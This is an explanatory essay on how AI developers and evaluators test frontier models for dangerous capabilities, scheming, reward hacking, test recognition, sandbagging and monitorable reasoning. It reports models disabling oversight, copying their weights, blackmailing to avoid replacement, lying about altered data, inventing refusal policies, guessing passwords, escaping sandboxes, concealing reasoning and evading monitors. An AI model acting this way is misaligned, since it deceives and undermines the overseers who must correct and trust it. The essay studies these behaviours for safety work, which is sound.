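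Its main example was biology, where it described a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model is low. But passing these tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. To learn more, Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people do experiments at a laboratory bench, but it still called the results ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

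The delay matters more when a trial's result is reassuring than when it is alarming. If an old model greatly helped novices, a developer could reasonably assume that a newer, more capable model would help them at least as much. But a finding that the old model made little difference would be much weaker evidence about its successor, so slow trials are poorly suited to showing that a model due for release next month is safe.

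Anthropic began applying the stricter protections when a model had clearly approached a threshold, even if the company could not tell whether the model had passed it. It switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. The ASL-3 rules for released models mainly address chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with fairly modest resources and expertise. To meet these rules, Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that check what users type and what the model writes and block dangerous material.

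In practice this reverses the burden of proof. A strict reading of the original if-then rule requires protections only once somebody shows that the model is dangerous, whereas the precautionary version requires them unless somebody can show that it isn't. The precautionary rule will sometimes put filters on a harmless model, which costs money and blocks some legitimate questions. That is reasonable if the possible harm is very large and the protection fairly inexpensive, and Anthropic reported that it had managed the ASL-3 measures at reasonable cost.

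OpenAI has used similar reasoning. It treated its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as "High" in biology and released it with the corresponding safeguards it already used for GPT-5. In August 2026, OpenAI said publicly that it could not rule out the higher "Critical" level in cybersecurity for Astra, and it tightened its internal protections before release.

This approach has two weaknesses. First, a company that acts because it is unsure has little evidence to persuade others. Anthropic acknowledged that its own uncertainty made a weak case for action by governments or the rest of the industry. Second, the company must be able to put the required protections in place, and Anthropic warned that the measures for its higher safety levels might be impossible for any one company to implement. A company that couldn't rule out a dangerous capability would then face a requirement it couldn't meet.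 Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy.

### Cybersecurity

Hacking is easier to test than biology because a simulated network is a reasonable stand-in for a real one. For years the standard exercise was "capture the flag", in which the player proves a break-in by finding a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on such exercises in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI did not state in that post how many attempts or how much computing each score took, so it's hard to know how much of the rise came from better elicitation. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company attributed the recent gains particularly to models that could work alone for longer.

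A score of 76% on puzzles does not show whether a model can break into a well-defended company. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers abilities of that kind, including substantial help with stealthy intrusions into businesses or industrial systems. OpenAI decided to plan and test as though every new model could reach that threshold.

*Cyber ranges* test more directly whether an agent could carry out a real attack. AISI builds these simulated networks with computers, services and weaknesses, and an agent has to work through a whole attack, from its first foothold to a final goal. AISI's 32-step range, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported soon afterwards that GPT-5.5 had also finished it, in two runs out of ten, compared with three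 for Mythos Preview. That difference is too small to show which model is better, but at either rate an attacker with several attempts would have had a good chance of success.

AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports on the hardest of them, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a business network whose builders planned its defences around likely threats. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run.

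| Range | Model | Runs that solved it | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None of 10 | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | Median 42.6 hours and $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Median 15.4 hours and $168 |

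The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI considered the results consistent with OpenAI's view that both models had reached the "Critical" level.

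The conditions favoured the models. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. A set-up error also gave the models more starting access than AISI had planned. No defenders were watching the network, and a real security team might have noticed an intruder during those 15 hours. Even so, AISI had tried to build a network without an easy way in, and the models found one without human help.

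When AISI tested models on Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it and the Astra models always did, so the success rate can't show how far apart the older and newer models are, or which Astra model is stronger. Time and cost still distinguish the Astra models, since GPT-6.2 Astra needed well under half the hours and money that GPT-6 Astra did.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", Constantin reported. A range with a live security team would be a harder and more realistic test. But it would need skilled people for every run, so cybersecurity testers, like biologists, might get their results only after the next model has been released.

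## Testing for deception, cheating and recognition of tests

Capability tests such as AISI's cyber ranges show what a model can do when given a goal, but not what else it might do while pursuing it. An agent may delete files, cheat on its task or hide a mistake without being asked to. From late 2024, developers therefore also tested models' *propensities*, meaning what they tend to do.

### The first scheming tests

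OpenAI's o1 system card of December 2024 included an outside test of each kind. METR measured capability by giving o1 multi-step tasks and repeatedly improving the scaffold to get better results. With a basic scaffold, o1 scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model in the comparison. With a scaffold that let it choose among six options at every step, o1 scored above Claude and roughly matched people who had two hours for each attempt. METR judged about 70% of the remaining failures to be spurious, so more work on the scaffold would probably have raised the score again.

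Apollo tested o1 for scheming by giving it a task on a computer and telling it to pursue a particular goal strongly. During the task, o1 came across clear evidence that its developer or user wanted something else. It could adopt their goal, openly pursue the goal it was given, or scheme by pursuing that goal in secret. In one scenario, o1 found memos about a plan to replace it with a new model, and Apollo checked whether it tried to copy its own weights over the new model's.

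| Behaviour | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o1 without the strong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to switch off oversight | 0% | 4% | 5% | Under 1% |
| Tried to copy its own weights | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Secretly altered data | 0% | 26% | 19% | 6% |

When Apollo asked o1 about the data it had altered, the model denied changing it or made up an explanation 99% of the time. In another test, o1 followed its developer's goals when it believed it was being evaluated, then switched to its own when it believed there was little oversight, in 37% of the scenarios.

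Apollo had told the model to pursue its goal strongly, so when the model protected that goal it was partly following instructions. The last column of the table gives the results without that instruction. o1 altered data about a third as often and hardly ever tried to switch off oversight, so the prompt explains most of the scheming but not all of it. Even then, Apollo had built the scenarios so that scheming was the best strategy, and OpenAI cautioned that they did not necessarily represent typical use. Apollo's tests showed that o1 could scheme, which was a new finding, but they did not measure how often it would do so for an ordinary customer.

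In any test of propensities, the result depends on the situations the tester invents. When METR tested abilities, it could push for the highest score it could get, because a success proves that the model has the ability, but a tendency to deceive has no equivalent maximum.

### What a full alignment assessment involves

Anthropic responded by testing its models in many invented situations. It published a broad alignment assessment with Claude 4 in May 2025. In its most famous test, Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that another model would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version, it threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other options, so the objection to Apollo's prompts applies here too.

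By September 2026, simulated workplaces like this were a small part of the process. Anthropic began assessing Mythos 5.1 during training, using other models to screen episodes for cheating, lying and misuse of passwords. People also read some of the transcripts and found that some training tasks rewarded bad behaviour. In these tasks, the model had to use a computer's graphical interface but reached a login screen without having been given a password. The model sometimes earned a reward by guessing a common one, such as "admin123".

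The largest part of the assessment is an automated audit. Anthropic has a list of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, mostly written by hand, and runs about 4,100 sessions on each model. In each session, an "investigator" model makes up a situation and tries to draw out unusual behaviour. It can write the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation), play the user, invent tools and their results, and write parts of the tested model's earlier replies. It can also go back to an earlier point and try something else, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. In some sessions the tested model gets real tools on an isolated computer, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's code or the beginning of a real session from inside the company. A separate "judge" model scores the results on several dozen measures, including fraud and flattery.

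Anthropic scores every session on every measure, including many irrelevant to the scenario, so the absolute scores mean little and Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 on overall misalignment. It ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models, but it was more likely than Opus 5 to believe a user who claimed, without proof, to have permission for something harmful.

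The investigator and the judge in this audit were both versions of Mythos 5, an older model from the same family as the one they were testing. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, warns that when evaluators come largely from one family of models, their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic has tested for one related problem, favouritism, by having models grade the same bad transcripts under different labels. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when told that Claude had written them, but only by about 0.1 points out of 10. This suggests that favouritism is slight, but it doesn't rule out blind spots that the whole family shares.

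Anthropic then compares the audit with what the model does in real work inside the company. In one case, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. This sort of behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. A test with 4,100 sessions could easily miss something that rare unless it was designed to provoke it.

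Finally, researchers examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A *natural language autoencoder* translates these activations into descriptions in words. Anthropic used one on an early version of Mythos 5.1, in a session where the model had rewritten the computer opponent for a browser game. The model told the user that one strategy had won decisively "in my runs", though it had no way to run anything. The tool's output described the passage as an invented account of an experiment. If that description is right, the model had some internal representation that the claim was false, which makes the claim closer to a lie than a mistake. But the descriptions are also generated by a model and may be wrong. Anthropic also chose mostly transcripts that already looked suspicious, so the examples don't show how common such cases are.

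*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) examined tests in which AISI set Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic acknowledged that outside evaluators, not its own tests, had caught the recent incidents of this kind.

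It responded by adding measures of attempts to escape a sandbox and of "motivated reasoning", in which a model reasons its way to a convenient conclusion, such as that a real computer is part of a simulation. It also listed the audit's known gaps, including very long tasks, groups of agents working together, languages other than English, and tasks that can't be completed without breaking the rules. Two months later, the card for Mythos 5.2 had sections on impossible tasks, sandbox escapes and publishing harmful code to public software libraries, judging by the contents of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

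OpenAI also built a new test after one of its internal models was involved in the July 2026 hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Another LessWrong post, *OpenAI’s Astra alignment claims are dubious*, questions how much had changed. OpenAI released the two models less than two months apart and plausibly trained them in similar ways, so it would have had to fix serious reward hacking very quickly.

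That argument depends on guesses about how OpenAI trained Astra, and a quick fix is possible. But a perfect score on a test built around a known failure is better evidence about that failure than about failures not yet found. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI similarly amended it to say that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings. It also clarified which tests it had written after training. The model can't have learned to pass those tests because they did not yet exist.

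Risk can rise even when the measured rate of misbehaviour is accurate and falling, because a more capable model may do more damage when it misbehaves. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, but also as the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk, according to hugobowne's summary (*Section 4a*).

### Counting reward hacks

Cheating is probably easier to count than scheming, because a tester can compare what the model did with what the task allowed. For coding tasks, Anthropic samples episodes from every step of training, so the figures don't depend only on the final version. A model reads each sampled episode, looks for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials, and judges whether each attempt earned a reward.

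It also runs separate tests after training. In one, the answer to a programming problem is already somewhere in the project, perhaps in an old version of the code. The model is allowed to look there, so finding the answer is no offence. Anthropic checks whether the model tells the user where the solution came from. The results for Mythos 5.1 show how much the rate depends on what the tester counts:

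| What Anthropic counted | Mythos 5.1 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Coding episodes in which cheating earned a reward | About 0.06% | 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models |
| Training episodes with an attempt to cheat | About 20% | Up to about 28% for other recent models |
| Training episodes with a clearly false final report | 0.18% | 0.59% for Opus 4.6 |
| Reward hacking in new computer-use tasks | About 15% | Moderately high in other Claude models too |
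| Using a leaked answer without telling the user | 70.1% | Higher for Opus 5 |
| Trying to get past a login screen without a password | 100% | 100% for every Claude model tested |

Quoted alone, the first row could suggest that Anthropic has nearly solved reward hacking, and the last that it has made no progress. The first row is low partly because it counts only cheating that earned a reward. Mythos 5.1 tried to cheat far more often, in about a fifth of the episodes that it shared with other recent models. The last two rows describe situations that invite a shortcut. Guessing a password may seem a minor offence when the task is otherwise impossible, but a company would not want an agent on its network that guesses passwords whenever it reaches a login screen.

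The computer-use results also show bad behavior spreading to new tasks. After finding the login problem, Anthropic wrote new tasks without it, and the model tried to get passwords there too. A review then found that about half of Anthropic's computer-use training environments either rewarded hacking or made it easy. Anthropic removed those environments from future training runs, but too late to change Mythos 5.1's training. It had used older models to check the environments for loopholes beforehand, but those models weren't capable enough to find them.

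A model's dishonesty can also lead evaluators to undercount cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) at first found a cheating rate near zero in almost every environment of a benchmark that tempts models to take shortcuts. The model's explanations were so convincing that some runs the automatic grader had marked as cheating looked like grader errors. On closer inspection, Fable 5.2 had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference was large enough to matter.

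### When the model recognises the test

In March 2026, Anthropic described a kind of cheating that depends on recognising a test. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, and then decrypted the answers. Evaluation awareness made the model look more capable than it was in these cases, but the bigger worry in alignment tests is that it makes a model look better behaved.

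Some arithmetic shows why. If a model recognises a fraction *a* of its tests, then:

observed rate = *a* × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. Testers will observe a misbehaviour rate of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10%, or 1%. If the model rarely suspects a test in real use, customers will see a rate close to 10%. A model that recognises every test will score zero whether it is trustworthy or behaves well only when it suspects a test, and running more tests of the same kind won't distinguish the two.

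The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to count how often it mentions being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did so in about 13% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit. A month later, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2025). These tests used exotic scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a financial crime. Like Sonnet 4.5, Haiku often mentioned that the scenarios looked like tests. Because they were all variations on three stories, Anthropic assumed that Haiku recognised them even when it didn't mention this, and did not trust the results.

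A developer can reasonably withhold a number it doesn't believe, but it is then left without a measurement. Models' awareness of being tested also kept rising. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested that it did not always put into words, so counting its remarks underestimates that awareness.

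Researchers can check a model's activations for signs that it recognises a test but hasn't said so. In one audit session, Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make the user's big decisions and pointing them towards friends and a therapist. Anthropic reported that, although nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, the output of a tool that puts activations into words described the exchange as a synthetic conversation under evaluation. That possibility appeared in the model's visible reasoning only much later.

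A third approach compares tests with real use. Anthropic has measured evaluation awareness using transcripts from its internal deployment. Testers have a bigger problem if a model can distinguish tests from real work, because a model that is equally suspicious of both can't use its suspicion to judge when it can safely misbehave.

None of these measurements shows whether awareness of being tested changes what the model does, so researchers have to alter that awareness and observe the effect. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal representations linked to being tested. The model then became modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and to help with misuse, while other results changed little, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Ordinary tests had therefore somewhat understated the risk of misuse. This is probably the most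 useful of the methods, but it depends on how well researchers can locate the right representations.

A crude way for an outsider to check whether a model behaves differently under test is to tell it that it is being tested. In one set of tests, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. On a task with a tempting shortcut, Fable 5.1 took the shortcut 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it, while Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice called it very tentative, but it suggests that the newer model had begun to behave better when it knew it was being tested.

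Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, also rose. They come from a judge that scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10, using readings of the model's internal state. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) noted that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema criticised Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The criticism is fair, because without such an estimate nobody can tell how far to adjust the audit's other scores.

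Awareness of being tested does not always improve behaviour. Anthropic also found cases in which Mythos 5.1 internally treated the environment as fake and then complied with a harmful request or took an unauthorised action, perhaps because nothing seemed to be at stake. The model may therefore behave worse in some tests than it would in real use. But a model that is careless whenever it believes a situation is simulated is still dangerous, because it may mistake a real situation for a simulation.

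A model could also recognise a capability test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Anthropic had a model review 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity and saw no sign that sandbagging had affected the results. Such a review would catch clumsy sandbagging more easily than skilful sandbagging. OpenAI admitted that if its model Astra sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", according to Transformer, a publication about AI. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked.

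In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk was low, but listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed. Testers have tried to make their scenarios more realistic by giving models real tools and code, but this approach is limited because a completely convincing test of whether an agent would harm real people would have to look exactly like a chance to harm them.

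### Training against scheming

Developers can try to train away scheming that they find in tests, as OpenAI and Apollo did in 2025 with o3 and o4-mini. They gave the models written principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding relevant information, and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. When they then tested both models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, o3's rate of covert actions had fallen from 13% to 0.4%.

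The improvement was smaller on conversations that resembled everyday use, where a model might claim to have improved a user's code when it hadn't. AI News' *OpenAI and Apollo Research tackle AI scheming with new evaluations* reported that deception in these conversations fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. The researchers measured the two results differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. They weren't sure why the second reduction wasn't larger, but thought the model's awareness of being evaluated was one likely factor.

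Test awareness also makes the first result, the drop in covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, hard to interpret. The researchers found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested. Training a model on principles against scheming could therefore lower the rate by making it less inclined to scheme or by making it better at recognizing tests for scheming. The drop is too large to dismiss, but an unknown part of it may come from better test recognition.

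In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026), Anthropic researchers used older Claude models to study which kinds of training carry over to situations unlike those in the training data. Training a model on cases that resembled a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits, apparently because the model had learned to handle only one type of scenario.

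Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas worked much better. The model's misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though in training it only gave advice about a human's problem and in the test it was itself tempted to misbehave. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. A plausible explanation is that the model learned reasons it could apply elsewhere, instead of a list of situations in which to be careful.

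This makes the result more convincing than one from a model trained on near-copies of the test. But the researchers still measured success with tests that a model might recognise, so awareness is still a problem. Doubts about alignment training also remain inside Anthropic. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing about the priorities of the company's interpretability team, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

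## Monitoring the chain of thought

Developers that can't be sure their tests show how a model will behave can also read its chain of thought while it works. An early example was the GPT-4o monitor described in the o1 system card, which looked for cases where the model knowingly gave the user false information or left out something important. OpenAI ran it on just over 100,000 o1-preview responses to synthetic prompts rather than on customers' conversations.

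The monitor flagged 180 responses, or 0.17%. In 91 of them, o1-preview withheld help because of a policy that did not exist. For instance, it refused to write a study plan for a university application after reasoning that this would be a kind of academic "doping". In another 43, the model made something up and its reasoning suggested that it knew, mostly when a user asked for references it could not look up. The remaining 46 were fairly harmless. OpenAI found no case in which the model deceived a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request.

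This result is less reassuring if the monitor missed many cases of deception. On a small validation set, the monitor was right 92% of the time. If it had wrongly flagged even 1% of honest responses in the main experiment, it would have flagged about a thousand responses instead of 180. So either nearly all its validation errors were cases of deception that it missed, or the validation examples were harder than ordinary conversations. In the first case, the true rate of deception was higher than 0.17%.

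### Why the reasoning is worth reading

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and several other organisations made the case for this kind of monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They gave two reasons why it might work. The first comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. For each token, information passes through a fixed number of layers in one direction. The model has to write down a result from the last layers before it can process that result again from the first layer. A long enough series of steps must therefore pass through the text, and so far models have mostly used words there as people do.

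The other reason is that models often write out their reasoning by habit, even on tasks they could do without writing anything. This also helps a monitor, but it is a weaker basis for safety because a model could lose the habit, or stop writing out its reasoning when doing so would reveal a problem.

In practice, models' reasoning has been surprisingly explicit about misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues list phrases such as "Let's hack" from the reasoning of models that went on to cheat. They also cite OpenAI research from March 2025, which found that a monitor could catch misbehaviour more effectively by reading the reasoning than by watching only the actions. For example, an edit to a test file may look like routine maintenance, but the reasoning can show that the model made it to cheat.

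Penalising a model whenever the monitor finds something bad in its reasoning can teach the model to hide its intent and carry on misbehaving. Developers therefore usually monitor the reasoning without using the results to reward or penalise the model. They can still use an alert to investigate a model or repair a faulty training task.

This rule is hard to follow. Korbak and colleagues point out that training a model to give pleasant answers may also change its reasoning, since many of the same weights produce both. Even using a monitor to find and fix tasks that models cheat on could, over several training runs, favour models whose cheating doesn't show in their reasoning. OpenAI also discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitoring. Redwood Research's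 *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

### Whether the reasoning is faithful

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested faithfulness by asking a model the same question with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer when given the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it. In those cases, the model's reasoning often did not mention the hint.

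This shows that a clean chain of thought doesn't prove that the process behind it was clean. It doesn't show that the models meant to deceive anyone, or that they could hide the reasoning behind a difficult plan. Choosing an answer that somebody has just suggested takes almost no reasoning, so the model has little need to write anything down, whereas breaking into a network unnoticed takes a great deal. Korbak and colleagues similarly criticized faithfulness tests in general for mostly using simple questions and not separating the reasoning a model needs to write down from the reasoning it merely tends to write down.

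Safety researchers have since paid more attention to *monitorability*, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. This standard is more practical because a chain of thought can leave out much of what influenced an answer and still reveal that the model is about to delete someone's files.

### How developers measure monitorability

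In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) proposed a simple check in which a language model grades a chain of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). The Google DeepMind researchers tested their grader on reasoning they had deliberately degraded, then applied it to several leading models, which scored well. They warned that this measures only how a model reasons by default. A model could still produce a legible chain of thought intended to mislead its readers.

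OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, introduced tests of the monitor's performance. One model does a task and another answers a question about what it did. The question may be whether a hint changed the answer, which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring monitorability*, combines two rates into a score called g-mean²:

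g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of bad cases that the monitor catches. The true negative rate is the share of good cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the good ones scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). One that flags everything has perfect recall but scores zero, because it clears nothing. In April 2026, OpenAI released most of the test data and the code for the score, so outsiders can run many of the same tests (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

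OpenAI also tests *controllability*, which is how well a model can shape its own reasoning on request. A tester might tell the model to reason only in lower-case letters or to avoid certain words relevant to the problem. A model that can't follow such instructions probably can't disguise a plan in its reasoning either. In March 2026, OpenAI announced encouraging results under the title *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (OpenAI, 2026).

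### Why one monitor is not enough

A monitor can have a high g-mean² even when most of its alarms are false, because the score ignores how rare misbehaviour is. Suppose a company monitors one million agent runs, and one in 10,000 is bad. A monitor that catches 95% of the bad runs and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the good ones has a g-mean² of about 0.95, but it flags about 1,000 good runs and 95 bad ones.

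| | Number of runs | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 100 | 95 |
| Good runs | 999,900 | About 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | About 1,095 |

Only about 9% of the alerts are real, so staff may soon stop checking them carefully. Raising the alert threshold would prevent many false alarms but let more bad runs through.

A better solution is to send the 1,095 alerts to a more careful reviewer. If this reviewer confirms 95% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones, about 90 real alerts and 10 false ones remain. The reviewer can also use a lot of computing because it reads only the flagged runs. If reviewing a run took as much computing as the run itself, reviewing every run would double the total, but reviewing only the flagged ones would add about 0.1%.

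OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system of this kind, announced on 18 August after the Hugging Face hack. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activations at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, starting with those that use less computing and moving on to those that use more. The investigators check the agent's tool use, whatever reasoning is available and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. The most serious alerts page staff, who follow new rules about when to stop the activity.

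OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. That is far above the 0.1% in the example, so OpenAI probably escalates many more runs, uses much more compute on each one, or has detectors that need a lot of compute themselves. This is a substantial overhead for a company that is short of computing power, but when OpenAI released Astra, it extended the monitoring to all customer use of the model that involves tools.

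Using several stages also has drawbacks, because a bad run that the detectors miss never reaches the investigators. The detectors therefore have to err on the side of raising alarms. In the Astra card, OpenAI reported a test in which it told models to sandbag on questions about dangerous subjects. The first layer of its production monitoring detected almost none of the sandbagging, even when the models had no instruction to hide it, so more careful reviewers at later stages would not have helped.

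The arithmetic above also assumes that the reviewer and the detector make different mistakes, but the same misleading explanation may fool both. In one OpenAI test, Astra secretly sent requests to a server outside the monitoring system while doing genuine benchmark work. It described the change as a small, isolated test, and a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions did not flag it.

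### What changed with Astra

Within six months of its encouraging results on chain-of-thought controllability, OpenAI released Astra, a model that was much better at shaping its reasoning. Astra's system card compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed an instruction about how to reason (OpenAI, reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeyed such an instruction (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
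| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught from the reasoning alone, when told to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |
| Solved a hard maths problem in secret without a monitor noticing | No | No |

In one example, OpenAI asked two models a history question and told them to think about anything else. Sol's chain of thought covered the question anyway, while Astra's described sunlight crossing a wooden desk. Astra still gave the right answer.

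The maths result weakens the argument that a model must write down difficult reasoning. The minutes are an estimate of how long a strong student would need, so they measure the difficulty of the problems, not the model's speed. AISI warned that Astra's figure may be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems in training. AISI also had limited time and could not test Astra's monitorability as an agent.

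Astra's reasoning still gave monitors less information than Sol's in the ordinary monitoring tests, where Astra had not been told to hide anything. Most of the gap came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of which were empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, much of the gap disappeared, but not all of it. On one set of medical questions, the patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a medical justification that appeared independent of that opinion. Anthropic's hint test had exposed the same failure. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its cheating as normal code organisation, while Sol was more likely to admit that it was bypassing a rule.

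Telling Astra about the monitor also changed its behaviour. OpenAI told it to attack a decoy system and, in some runs, mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning but not its actions. The monitor caught every successful attack in the runs without this warning, but substantially fewer in the runs with it, because Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in a few attacks none at all. OpenAI had not asked it to avoid detection in these runs. A monitor that could also see the actions still caught every attack.

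Monitoring reasoning and actions together also helped in most of the other tests. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a simulated version of its own systems, a sensitive monitor with the full record caught almost all of the sabotage. OpenAI also asked both models to secretly solve a hard maths problem during a coding task. It chose problems that Astra could solve only by writing out its reasoning, and a monitor with the full record always noticed. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't conceal complex reasoning inside text about something else, so the risk may largely be limited to misbehaviour that takes little thought.

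*Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, disputes that conclusion. A model could use its chain of thought for the innocent-looking parts of a harmful task and leave out only the purpose. The maths test doesn't rule this out, because the monitor knew to look for an irrelevant maths problem, and any work on one would reveal what the model was doing. But steps towards sabotaging software may look much like steps towards improving it.

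Monitoring actions alone is not a dependable fallback. Astra scored better than Sol on action-only monitoring, but partly because it was clumsier. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, but Astra put them in conspicuous encoded comments while Sol used acrostics and image metadata. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported for AISI that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

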